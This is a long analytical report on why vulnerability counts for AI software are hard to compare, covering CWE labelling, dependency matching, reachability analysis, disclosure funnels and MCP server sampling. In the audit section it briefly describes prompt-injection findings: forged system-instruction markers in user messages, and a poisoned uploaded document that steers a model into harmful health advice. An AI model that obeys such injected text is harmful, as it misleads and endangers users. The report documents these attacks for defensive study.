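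Even counts of the same type of error can be hard to compare. CWE-22 is the general label for path traversal, which means using a crafted file path to escape the permitted folder. It appears 18 times in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected and 43 times in the larger dataset of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also counted four narrower CWE types as path traversal, which brought their total to 130, or about a quarter of all their entries. Comparing only the CWE-22 rows would miss two-thirds of the path traversal flaws in their dataset.

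A single mistake can also produce several entries. Wang and colleagues found that 24 ineffective fixes led to 34 further vulnerabilities in their dataset. MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, had a flaw that let attackers delete files outside the intended folder by encoding the path. The developers changed the check, but the new version decoded paths twice and mishandled tabs, so attackers could get around it again, and this bypass received a second CVE number.

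It is also unclear whether AI software has new kinds of coding error. Shifat and colleagues found none, but counts of existing labels can easily miss a kind of error that has no label. Of the 29 framework advisories in *Security in the Wild*, 15 had no CWE type. Some of these described familiar memory errors, while others involved features specific to LLMs, such as the reuse of stored results for prompts that begin the same way. Wang and colleagues put 28 vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, the entry for unchecked model output, but another analyst could have labelled many of them as code injection or SQL injection.

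The percentages from these studies therefore aren't directly comparable, though the broad patterns are more so. In all three datasets most flaws are of familiar kinds, and Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found that the kind depends on the type of software. Applications mainly had web flaws, such as those that let attackers make a server contact an address of their choice. Frameworks mainly had crashes, memory errors and unsafe deserialization.

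### Matching dependencies

Dependency matching can measure the share of projects that list vulnerable dependencies, which an advisory count cannot. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open-source LLMs. They report that, among the LLMs that have a dependency file, 75.8% list at least one vulnerable package version.

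The 75.8% figure represents 25 of the 33 repositories that had a file listing the packages they needed. The other 19 of the 52 repositories had no such file, so the method couldn't assess them. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of repositories with such a file as 30, which would raise the share to 83%. The result applies to the code published with a model. Someone who downloads only the model and runs it with other software may use none of the listed packages.

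The count also depends on how the versions listed in a file are matched to known flaws. Some files specify an exact version, such as StarCoder's, which lists version 4.28.1 of the Transformers library, a version with known flaws. Others give a range, and Liu and colleagues counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. Under this rule, a file that allows version 2.0 or later of a package counts as vulnerable if 2.0 has a flaw, even if 2.1 fixed it. A new installation would normally fetch the latest version, which has the fix.

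By this rule, 28.5% of ranges and 19.8% of exact versions were vulnerable. The researchers conclude that ranges carry more security risk. The opposite could be true for new installations, since only a range lets the installer choose a patched version.

Liu and colleagues also collected 890 known vulnerabilities in packages that the 52 repositories import, and found that half stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected release. This figure describes the packages, not the LLM projects that import them. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the vulnerabilities. Django is a general web framework and Ansible is a tool for managing servers, so much of the result has little to do with language models.

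The starting dates are also uncertain. If an advisory says only that every version before the fix is affected, a study may count the delay from the package's first release, even if the developers introduced the error years later. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues explicitly made this assumption when they estimated how long projects took to fix flaws. It probably makes many delays look longer than they were. But the dataset can't include flaws that nobody has disclosed yet, some of which may last much longer.

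### What a version match leaves open

A version match doesn't show that a project uses the faulty code, that anyone installed that version, or that an attacker can supply the input needed to trigger the flaw. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the repositories call the vulnerable code.

Matching can also miss packages. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tested two scanning tools on Gym, OpenAI's library for reinforcement learning. Its dependency file listed 15 packages, but the tools detected only the five with exact version numbers. The researchers then generated a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages require. With this file, the tools detected 32 packages and found no known vulnerabilities in them. That result applies to the versions in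 the new lock file, and an older installation could have different versions.

A complete list of Python packages may still leave out compiled code inside them. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 packages whose Python code can reach a vulnerable function in a bundled library written in another language. For each package, the researchers wrote a short program that called it in the ordinary way and confirmed with a debugger that the vulnerable function ran. Together, these packages are downloaded more than 47 million times a month. A tool that checks only the names and versions of Python packages would not detect the libraries inside them.

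### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis tries to rule out matches in which the program never uses the vulnerable code. A tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and looks for a path from any point where the program can start to the vulnerable function. This requires knowing which function has the flaw, and Zhou and colleagues note that most advisories don't give that information in machine-readable form. The vulnerability database for the Go programming language is an exception.

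For other languages, Zhou and colleagues checked 113 matches in 16 repositories by hand and confirmed nine, a precision of 8%. In one Ruby project, ten matches came from a large general-purpose library. Most of these concerned attacks through web requests, but the project used only a small, unrelated part of the library and never loaded the vulnerable modules.

Other studies used different methods and also ruled out many matches. *CAPE* (2026) applied static analysis to 30 projects. In *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), reviewers spent about half an hour on each of 75 cases from large open-source projects.

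| Study | Matches examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, four languages | 113 | Check of whether the project uses the vulnerable function, and manual review | 42 passed the usage check; reviewers confirmed 9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Go only | 121 | Automated call analysis | 31 reachable |
| *CAPE* | 6,138 | Static reachability analysis | 3,482 not ruled out |
| Shi and colleagues | 75 | Expert review | 22 affected, 38 unreachable, 15 unaffected for other reasons |

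These results don't give a single correction factor for other counts. In *CAPE*, the unreachable share ranged from zero to 76.1% across individual projects, and averaged 27.4% for Python projects and 53.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript projects. The researchers attribute the difference between the averages to JavaScript projects typically installing many tools that developers use only while building the software. The cases in *VEX-Bench* are unusual because they come from proposed code changes that mention a CVE and alter a dependency file, so somebody had already thought each flaw worth responding to.

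One also cannot simply reduce the 75.8% figure by the share of irrelevant matches, because it counts repositories, and a repository remains on the list as long as one of its matches is relevant. If a project has ten matches and each independently has a 10% chance of being relevant, the chance that at least one is relevant is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the manual check by Zhou and colleagues, 92% of the matches were false, but four of the 16 repositories still had at least one confirmed match, so the number of affected repositories fell by only 75%.

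### When reachability analysis is wrong

A reachable function may still be impossible to exploit, because the path to it may depend on a setting that is off by default or on conditions that can never all hold at once. Shi and colleagues tested OSV-Scanner, Google's dependency scanner, on their 30 Go cases. Version matching flagged 29 cases, including all seven in which the vulnerability affected the project. With reachability analysis turned on, the scanner flagged 21 cases, including six of those seven. Precision rose only from 24.1% to 28.6%, and recall fell from 100% to 85.7%.

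AI agents did better at this task. Across all 75 cases, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 88.7% and a recall of 72.7%, compared with 27.4% and 77.3% for OSV-Scanner's version matching. Newer models may do better, but an agent with this recall would leave more than a quarter of the real cases out of a count, so its results would need correction too.

A tool can wrongly class code as unreachable because its call graph is incomplete. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) checked such results by running the programs. Their tool used Joern, a code analysis program, to build call graphs for two Python command-line programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, it classed 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those ran when the researchers used the program. In Sublist3r, which searches for the subdomains of a website, 19 of the 24 functions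 classed as unreachable ran.

The main problem was indirect calls. When a user types a command, asciinema looks up the code registered for it, stores that code in a variable and calls it through the variable. The call graph had no link for this step, so everything beyond it appeared unreachable. Restoring four missing links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Five of the six security findings in the two programs were also wrongly marked unreachable, since all five were in functions that ran.

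The researchers chose two programs for which Joern and a manually built call graph disagreed, so these error rates are not typical of Python software. But the cause, indirect calls, is probably relevant to AI agents too, because agent frameworks often keep a list of tools and call whichever one the model selects. A reachability analyzer that can't follow these calls could wrongly mark every vulnerable package those tools use as unreachable.

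Running the software avoids this problem for the cases a tester tries. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish code that is present, code that is reachable, code that runs and code whose flaw has a harmful effect. They took 52 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, agent tools and their dependencies, and built an input and a complete agent task for each. In 51 cases the flaw had a security effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder. In 32 of these, the effect was still visible in the text the tool returned to the model.

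Ji and colleagues designed the inputs to meet the conditions for each flaw. They did not estimate how often ordinary use would meet those conditions, so the 51 out of 52 does not measure how often vulnerable dependencies matter. Their result shows that conventional flaws in dependencies can have real effects inside an agent, but the manual reviews show that many version matches have no such effect.

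## How disclosure shapes the figures

Advisory studies and dependency matching can count only disclosed flaws. Disclosure takes several steps, and some flaws drop out at each one. A project's advisory count therefore depends on how many flaws it has and on how people look for and handle them.

### From flaw to record

A flaw usually becomes a fully documented public record in six steps:

1. Someone examines the code that contains it.
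2. That person, or their tool, recognises the flaw.
3. They report it to the maintainers.
4. The maintainers accept that it is a vulnerability.
5. An authorised organisation gives it an identifier and publishes a record.
6. A database adds details, such as a severity score and a list of affected products.

If a project has N flaws, the expected number of fully documented records is:

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

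Each p is the share of flaws that pass its step, out of those that passed the previous step. A study that counts identifiers and ignores the added details can leave out p₆.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for one project that people audit often and one that they neglect.

| | Audited project | Neglected project |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 20 | 100 |
| Someone examines the code | 90% | 10% |
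| They recognise the flaw | 50% | 50% |
| They report it | 90% | 80% |
| The maintainers accept it | 90% | 50% |
| It receives an identifier | 80% | 50% |
| **Expected published records** | **5.8** | **1.0** |
| A database adds details | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected records with details** | **2.9** | **0.5** |

The neglected project has five times as many flaws but about a sixth as many records, so a developer choosing by advisory count would pick the project with more flaws. Most of the gap in records comes from the first step, how much of the code people examine. If people examined 90% of the neglected project's code, its expected number of published records would rise from one to nine with no change to the software.

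The formula simplifies the process. Flaws can skip a step, for example when a CVE assigner publishes a record that the vendor disputes. One flaw can also produce two records, as happened with the Figma server. Each p is an average, but serious or obvious flaws probably pass most steps more easily than obscure ones, so published records are not a random sample of a project's flaws.

### Whether anyone looks

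In late 2024 the security firm Ada Logics audited 25 widely used open-source AI projects, including LangChain, Ollama and Transformers. It worked with Alpha-Omega, which funded the audit, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF). Korczynski and Korczynski, the auditors, report that 13 of the projects had CVEs from the previous two years. They looked for signs of earlier security work in the other 12 and found none.

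The auditors describe this as a correlation between a lack of security research and a lack of disclosures. The correlation is partly true by definition, because a CVE is a sign that somebody examined the software. But it means that the absence of CVEs for those 12 projects is very weak evidence that they were safe.

The auditors then spent four hours reviewing each project's code and found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities. In one application, markers separated ordinary messages from system instructions, which have higher privileges. The application did not remove these markers from users' messages, so an attacker could type them and pass off a message as a system instruction.

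Another application let users ask a model questions about uploaded documents. An attacker who controlled one document could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore the other documents. The auditors demonstrated the harm but could not trace it to a particular line of code, and a scanner that looks for faulty lines would probably miss it.

Only one of the projects' earlier CVEs belonged to a category on OWASP's list of AI risks, and it was a traditional flaw that could lead to prompt injection. Two auditors looking for AI-specific flaws found ten in about 100 hours of review. The earlier CVEs may therefore include so few such flaws partly because people had been looking for other kinds. This could also partly explain why some studies of advisories find mostly familiar coding errors.

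The auditors also set up fuzzing for one project, which means feeding the program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. If each of those ten received an advisory, the project would look much less safe than before, even though its developers could now fix the bugs.

The auditors reported the ten flaws privately and did not publish which project had which flaw, how many the maintainers fixed, or whether any received identifiers. This makes the audit's effect on the public record hard to determine, and readers can't check whether the flaws were in the projects that previously had no CVEs.

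Sixteen of the 25 projects had no security policy, the document that tells people how to report a flaw privately. Two were entirely inactive. Someone who finds a flaw in such a project may not know where to send it or may never get an answer.

### Evidence from bug bounties

Bug bounty sites give finders a place and a reason to report vulnerabilities. In *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 reports from huntr, the bounty site that supplied most of the records in the study by Wang and colleagues. Ayala and Garcia found that maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the vulnerabilities in AI projects, compared with 99.7% in other projects.

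Ayala and Garcia take the difference as a sign that flaws in AI software are harder to patch, but the two groups of reports come from different periods. The reports on other projects date from September 2021 to September 2023, and those on AI projects from September 2023 to February 2025. The AI projects' maintainers therefore had less time to produce fixes.

The security company Protect AI bought the huntr site in mid-2023 and limited it to AI projects, with higher payments for people who find flaws. The 99.7% fix rate is so high that it may partly reflect which of the older reports became public. The comparison shows that many reported flaws in AI projects had no fix when the researchers collected their data, but it can't separate the effect of AI software from the effects of time or the site's rules.

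Reviewing the AI reports took 85.7 days on average, and 81.5% of the reviews took between one and three months. A study of advisories that ends in December will therefore probably miss many of the flaws reported that autumn. Later totals for the same period could be higher even if no one has found a new flaw.

About 72% of the bounty reports on AI projects that had a severity rating were rated high or critical, compared with about 25% of NVD entries from 2022. The difference may reflect worse flaws in AI projects, but bounty hunters also have a financial reason to focus on serious flaws, and different assessors may have rated the two sets.

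Reviewers marked a larger share of the AI reports "Informative" or "Not Applicable", which Ayala and Garcia suggest may indicate more critical reviewing. These reports drop out at the fourth step. Later, 44.4% of the CVE numbers given to the AI vulnerabilities were missing from the NVD, which the researchers partly attribute to NIST's processing problems in 2024. A study that searched only the NVD would have missed these vulnerabilities.

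### Rejected reports and silent fixes

One of the most detailed public accounts of the whole chain comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software. The figures cover software in general, so they are not a measurement of AI projects. Its disclosure dashboard gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
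| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Findings reported without this review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |
| Identifiers | 733 (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories) |

These stages don't form a simple funnel, because most of the reports bypassed the outside review and the last row counts identifiers instead of findings. One finding can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory, and at least four findings on the public list have two CVE numbers each, so fewer than 733 findings have an identifier.

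Many findings had not been disclosed outside the programme. Fewer than a third of the confirmed findings had gone to maintainers through the reviewed route, a delay Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Maintainers had patched about 12% of everything reported, but many of the reports were recent, so this figure reflects work still in progress.

The dashboard also records silent fixes, in which maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted an earlier version from 22 May, which gives a rough idea of how common they are. Maintainers had then patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Of those 97, 88 had an identifier and the other nine were silent fixes, at least up to that date.

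Nine out of 97 is probably a poor guide to silent fixes in general. A maintainer who receives a formal report from a large company may be more likely to publish an advisory than one who finds and fixes an error alone. When a maintainer fixes an error alone and publishes nothing, there is no report to count, users of the old version get no alert, and a dependency scanner will show that version as clean.

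Rejected reports are just as hard to count because organisations define rejection differently. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, and Anthropic calls this share the true positive rate. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, meaning real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to address, for example because they fall outside the project's security boundary. The share of findings that would add a new vulnerability to the public record must be lower.

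Maintainers can judge findings much less favourably. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, assessed five findings from one of Anthropic's models and judged three to be false positives, one a bug with no security impact and one a vulnerability. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but counting every finding as a vulnerability here would have given five times the number Stenberg accepted.

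Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A count of serious flaws could therefore fall by almost half between discovery and publication solely because the maintainers' ratings replaced Claude's.

Findings are also lost when reporting is delayed. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November the dashboard's total of reported findings fell because Anthropic had discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings. Anyone who cites such a total should give its date.

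### Who learns of a flaw, and when

Research groups and companies stop at different points in this chain. Researchers can publish a count of findings as soon as their scanner finishes. *Agent Smith in Action*, for example, reports 27,123 findings from the second step, and the researchers had tried to reproduce only a small sample. An advisory database would show far fewer flaws for the same servers even if every finding were correct.

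A count also depends on when it ends. If a count of accepted reports had ended at the vendor's first reply, it would have left out the browser server's upload flaw, which the vendor later patched.

Disclosure practices also differ among companies:

| Case | Who learned first | What stayed private | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva's report on the Figma server | The maintainers, 12 weeks before the advisory | Technical details, until a public pull request exposed them after two weeks | Two CVE numbers and a GitHub advisory |
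| The audit by Korczynski and Korczynski | The maintainers of each project | Which project had which flaw | None published with the findings |
| Anthropic's main programme | The maintainers, in many cases after outside review | The project and the type of flaw, until the disclosure window closes | 733 by November 2026 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Maintainers who signed up for scans | Unvalidated findings, with no mandatory deadline | Left to the maintainers |

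Before Anthropic's main programme publishes the details of a finding, it publishes a hash, which is a short code computed from the text of the report. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the full report can recompute it to verify that the report existed when the hash was published and hasn't been altered since, though not that the finding was correct.

The flaws found by the audit and the scanner are much harder to trace through public records. Withholding details can protect users, but then outsiders can't tell whether a flaw in the published total already appears in a database. Adding such a total to an advisory count could count some flaws twice.

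### AI-led discovery in 2026

AI models have changed both the volume and the quality of vulnerability reports. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write that early AI-generated reports were mostly "AI Slop", but that such reports improved markedly a few months into 2026. Their guide, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, is based on the experience of maintainers and security engineers.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, gives a similar account. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, quotes Arapov as calling AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling". Arapov said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better, and particularly valued reports with a working exploit because an engineer can check them immediately.

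OSS Scanner is a free service that sends AI-generated findings to maintainers without human review. Penetration testers, who attack software to test its security, assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the service, in 48 projects. According to Pogorelec, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

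The scanner's precision in this sample was therefore 99% if duplicates count as correct, and 88% if only the 85 non-duplicates do. The first figure measures how well the scanner recognises flaws, while the second is more useful for predicting how many new records could follow. Neither includes findings of medium or low severity, and Anthropic acknowledges that the reports can overstate severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

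Duplicate reports are a growing burden because many people now run similar tools on the same code. Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a dozen people reporting one problem to a project at about the same time, which leaves the maintainers to read a dozen reports and publish one advisory. Anthropic also says the bottleneck is the human capacity to triage, report and patch flaws. AI raises the first two shares in the formula, but the extra load may lower the later ones.

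The increase won't be even across projects. OSS Scanner prioritizes established projects that matter for infrastructure, and is meant for teams that can already keep up with serious reports. This is a sensible use of limited capacity, since too many reports could overwhelm a small project. But well-run projects will probably gain more advisories than neglected ones as a result, as in the invented example.

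Many of the new flaws have not yet led to known attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by the security company VulnCheck, combines a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with the company's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Of the 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities on these lists, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited. The report describes this as close to the 1.4% rate it gives for all vulnerabilities.

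The two percentages measure slightly different things. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, divided by the number of CVEs published in those six months. Of the 495 exploited vulnerabilities, 148 had been public for more than a year. Without them the rate would be about 1.0%, so AI-discovered flaws might be slightly more likely to be exploited than other recent ones. But the 1.3% is based on only 14 cases and has a margin of error from about 0.8% to 2.2%, so the data don't show a clear difference.

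The rate could also rise, because evidence of exploitation often emerges long after a vulnerability is published. In this period, VulnCheck added vulnerabilities to its exploited list a median of 80 days after the CVE's publication. Many of the AI-discovered flaws may have been public for less time than that.

VulnCheck's list probably omits some flaws that AI helped to find, because a CVE record can help in counting AI discoveries only if it clearly credits the finder. When VulnCheck searched CVE records soon after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vulnerability-finding programme, 75 records mentioned the company. Only 40 credited its researchers, and one named the programme.

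The 1.3% describes flaws that AI found in products such as Windows and the Linux kernel, so it is not an exploitation rate for AI software. For AI software, VulnCheck counted 28 vulnerabilities with known exploitation in the same half-year, in products including Langflow, Ollama and MLflow. Its decoy machines recorded attacks on ten of them. In Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, attackers stole credentials and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. The count of 28 has no denominator, so it can't show what share of flaws in AI software attackers exploit.

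The same report compares 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing with 126 published CVEs and concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped. The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because most of the findings were still waiting for triage or disclosure. Using either 23,019 or 126 alone as the number of vulnerabilities found would be misleading. Anthropic has since expanded its public ledger from 1,611 entries to 7,349.

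### How the databases handle the load

The CVE Program had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by 18 September, and a forecast put the year's total at 96,000 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). The total passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). If both counts follow the same rules, the program published CVEs about twice as fast in those two months as it had earlier in the year.

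O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, attributes the rise to AI-assisted research. Such a sudden change almost certainly reflects discovery and reporting more than software quality, since most of the software predates 2026.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a framework for the CVE Program on 22 September. It covers governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. Possible measures include the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often records need correction after publication. These measures would be useful to researchers, but Mascellino notes that the framework sets no targets or deadlines.

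NIST has responded by doing less for each record in the National Vulnerability Database. It added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. When it introduced its priorities in April 2026, it moved unprocessed CVEs from before 1 March into a "Not Scheduled" category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the assigner had supplied one, and it now reanalyses a changed record only if it knows the change affects the details it added. Users can ask for an exception by email.

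NIST continues to list every CVE, so the policy should not reduce a simple count, but it does affect counts that depend on added details. For example, a search for critical flaws in a list of AI products will miss any record without a score or a product name, even if the flaw is critical. Researchers can account for this by reporting how many records lack each field, instead of treating a blank as a "no".

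NIST's approach may change again. In August it asked for public comments on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE system.

MITRE has acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records have inaccurate publication timestamps (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. Until then, studies that measure monthly trends or the delay between a vulnerability report and its publication should check CVE dates against the project's repository or its GitHub advisory.

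## Populations, samples and units of count

Scanners and manual audits can find undisclosed flaws, so their results depend less on how maintainers handle reports than on which software the researchers examined and what they counted.

### From population to sample

The target population is everything researchers want to draw conclusions about, such as all MCP servers in use. The sampling frame is the list they draw from, such as a registry, and the sample is the part of that list they select, which can be all of it. Attrition is the loss of selected items that turn out to be missing, broken or impossible to test. *Same Name, Different Server*, for example, selected all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry, but its author could fetch and scan code for only 14,353.

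A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for what the researchers never examined. If they examined a share c of the population and found a rate r there, the rate for the whole population is:

c × r + (1 − c) × m

Here m is the rate in the unexamined part of the population, which is usually unknown. If researchers examined 66% of the population and found flaws in 10% of that part, the overall rate could in principle be anywhere from 6.6% to 40.6%.

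Studies of AI software mostly use six kinds of frame, each with its own bias.

| Frame | Main bias | Likely effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full registry | Includes many small, little-used projects and leaves out unregistered ones | Down, because small projects give a scanner less code to flag |
| Marketplace crawl | Includes empty, abandoned and duplicate listings | Down if empty listings stay in the denominator |
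| GitHub keyword search | Includes experiments and unrelated projects that mention the word | Up for neglected experiments, down for projects with little code |
| Most popular projects | Favours large projects that many people have examined | Up for advisories and for findings per project |
| Internet-facing hosts | Leaves out local programs and often servers that turn strangers away | Up, especially for missing authentication |
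| A vendor's customers | Favours organisations that run a lot of software | Up for the share with at least one flaw |

These directions are tendencies and can depend on the measure. For example, popular projects have more advisories and findings, but the registry census found that they may be slightly safer than obscure projects of the same size.

The sample from a keyword search also depends on how the search engine ranks and limits its results. Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues, in *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software*, searched GitHub for "huggingface" and obtained 990 repositories. GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the 990 are probably the highest-ranked matches, not all of them.

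### What marketplaces list

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 server listings from six third-party marketplaces between July and September 2025. It discarded 8,890 of them (52.4%) as invalid or of little value.

The filter excluded empty placeholders, unmodified templates, projects with no changes for 12 months, and forks (copies of a repository under another account) with no changes of their own. It was 93.5% accurate in a manual check of 500 entries.

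| Marketplace | Servers listed | Valid servers | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 16,646 | 7,223 | 43.4% |
| MCP Market | 14,280 | 3,765 | 26.4% |
| Smithery | 6,751 | 2,588 | 38.3% |
| PulseMCP | 6,013 | 3,576 | 59.5% |
| MCP Servers | 2,136 | 997 | 46.7% |
| Cursor.directory | 1,600 | 1,197 | 74.8% |
| All six, without duplicates | 16,950 | 8,060 | 47.6% |

Counting invalid listings can roughly halve a measured rate. If 806 of the 8,060 valid servers had a flaw and none of the discarded entries did, the rate would be 10% among valid servers but 4.8% among all listings. However, some discarded entries may well have flaws, such as abandoned servers that nobody is patching but people can still install. Removing these probably lowers the measured rate, while removing empty placeholders raises it.

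The rule about abandoned projects also seems to have worked imperfectly, since Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, less than a year before the crawl ended, so those servers would have last been updated before the protocol's release. Some of them may not be MCP servers, or the dates may be wrong.

The six marketplaces have 47,426 listings in total, so merging the lists without removing duplicates would count each server 2.8 times on average. That average is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that only 32.3% of projects appear in more than one marketplace. MCP.so alone has nearly as many listings as there are distinct servers. Unless MCP.so lists many servers twice, most of the servers on MCP Market must also be on MCP.so.

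### Servers on the public internet

*Exposed by Design* looked for running servers instead. Its author gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of web security certificates, package registries, GitHub, marketplaces and three search engines for internet-connected systems. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and confirmed the server if the reply was valid.

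| Run in July 2026 | Candidates | Confirmed servers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The four runs confirmed 640 servers, counting each server once. Censys, a company that scans the internet, had listed more than 21,000 MCP endpoints in May, so the study's count was about 3% of that estimate.

The real coverage is probably better, because not every search result is a working server. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, started with 28,715 candidates from two such search engines and confirmed 7,973. However, 640 is still only 8% of that smaller number. Such totals also go out of date quickly. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that Censys found AI-related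 infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months.

Internet scans miss local MCP servers because an AI application starts them on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with them directly, without using the network. *Exposed by Design* acknowledges that most MCP servers may be local. Its results don't apply to these servers, where a missing password, for example, matters much less because outsiders can't contact them.

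Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. The study attributes this mainly to short-lived deployments, such as test servers that developers start and then delete. Some servers may have been only temporarily unavailable, since a server on a laptop can fail one check and pass the next. The program's own performance may also have varied, because the number of confirmed servers more than tripled between the second and third runs while the number of candidates rose by only 13%.

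Turnover can change a rate even if nobody changes any code. The study rated 41 servers in the third run as critical, and only nine of these were missing from the fourth, a much lower share than for servers in general. The critical share of confirmed servers rose from 8.8% to 11.8% in three days, mainly because other servers had disappeared.

The researcher fully audited 414 of the 640 servers. The rest refused the test messages, sent replies that the program could not use, or went offline before their audit was complete. Servers that refuse messages from unknown senders may well be better protected, and the researcher reports being unable to bound the resulting bias.

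Its best-known result is that 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way to log in and grant an application limited access. Among all 640 servers, the share without OAuth could be anywhere from 59.4%, if all 226 unaudited servers had it, to 94.7%, if none did. The range excludes servers that required a login before replying to the opening message, because the program never confirmed them.

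Zhou and colleagues found that about 70% of the servers they surveyed lacked OAuth. Their count included servers that asked for credentials, which probably explains part of the difference. But 40.55% of their servers required no credentials, compared with 106 of 464 (23%) in the third run of *Exposed by Design*. The two surveys differ in opposite directions on two closely related measures, so they may also have classified servers differently.

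Attrition was even heavier when Zhou and colleagues tested how well servers implement OAuth. They found 2,428 servers that use it and kept the 1,118 that let new applications register automatically. They then removed 387 duplicates, 573 servers they could not test and 39 others, which left 119, all with at least one flaw. This is strong evidence about those 119 servers, but they are less than 5% of the OAuth servers the team found. The servers they could not test included 316 behind strict company access controls, and these servers were probably more secure than average.

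### What one "vulnerability" can be

Vulnerability totals depend on the unit of count, even for the same software. Lazarine and colleagues at Indiana University built a pipeline that collected 373,634 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 39,115 repositories from GitHub. They report 6,751,739 vulnerabilities.

Each of these "vulnerabilities" is one unconfirmed finding from Bandit, Flawfinder or Semgrep, all rule-based static scanners. A finding might be a possible password in the code, or the use of Python's pickle module even where no attacker could supply a harmful file. The scanners rated 83% of the findings as low severity.

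The pipeline scanned only the repositories, and only about 11% of the models link to one. Dividing the total by the number of models would therefore give a meaningless figure of 18 "vulnerabilities" per model.

| Source of the repositories | Repositories | Findings | Findings per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in research papers | 3,393 | 324,695 | 96 |
| Links in model descriptions | 6,554 | 510,346 | 78 |
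| Hugging Face's own account | 111 | 1,915 | 17 |
| Forks of those 111 | 28,067 | 5,834,884 | 208 |
| Keyword search | 990 | 79,899 | 81 |

Forks account for 86% of the total. Without them, 916,855 findings remain, of which 87,158 are high severity.

A fork begins as a copy, so one error in an original can appear in the total thousands of times. But copying alone can't explain the counts, because the average fork has 172 low-severity findings, while the 111 originals have 130 combined. In an account of an earlier run, Indiana University reports that people who forked a repository often introduced new flaws or kept ones that the original had since fixed. The pipeline may also have processed forks and originals differently.

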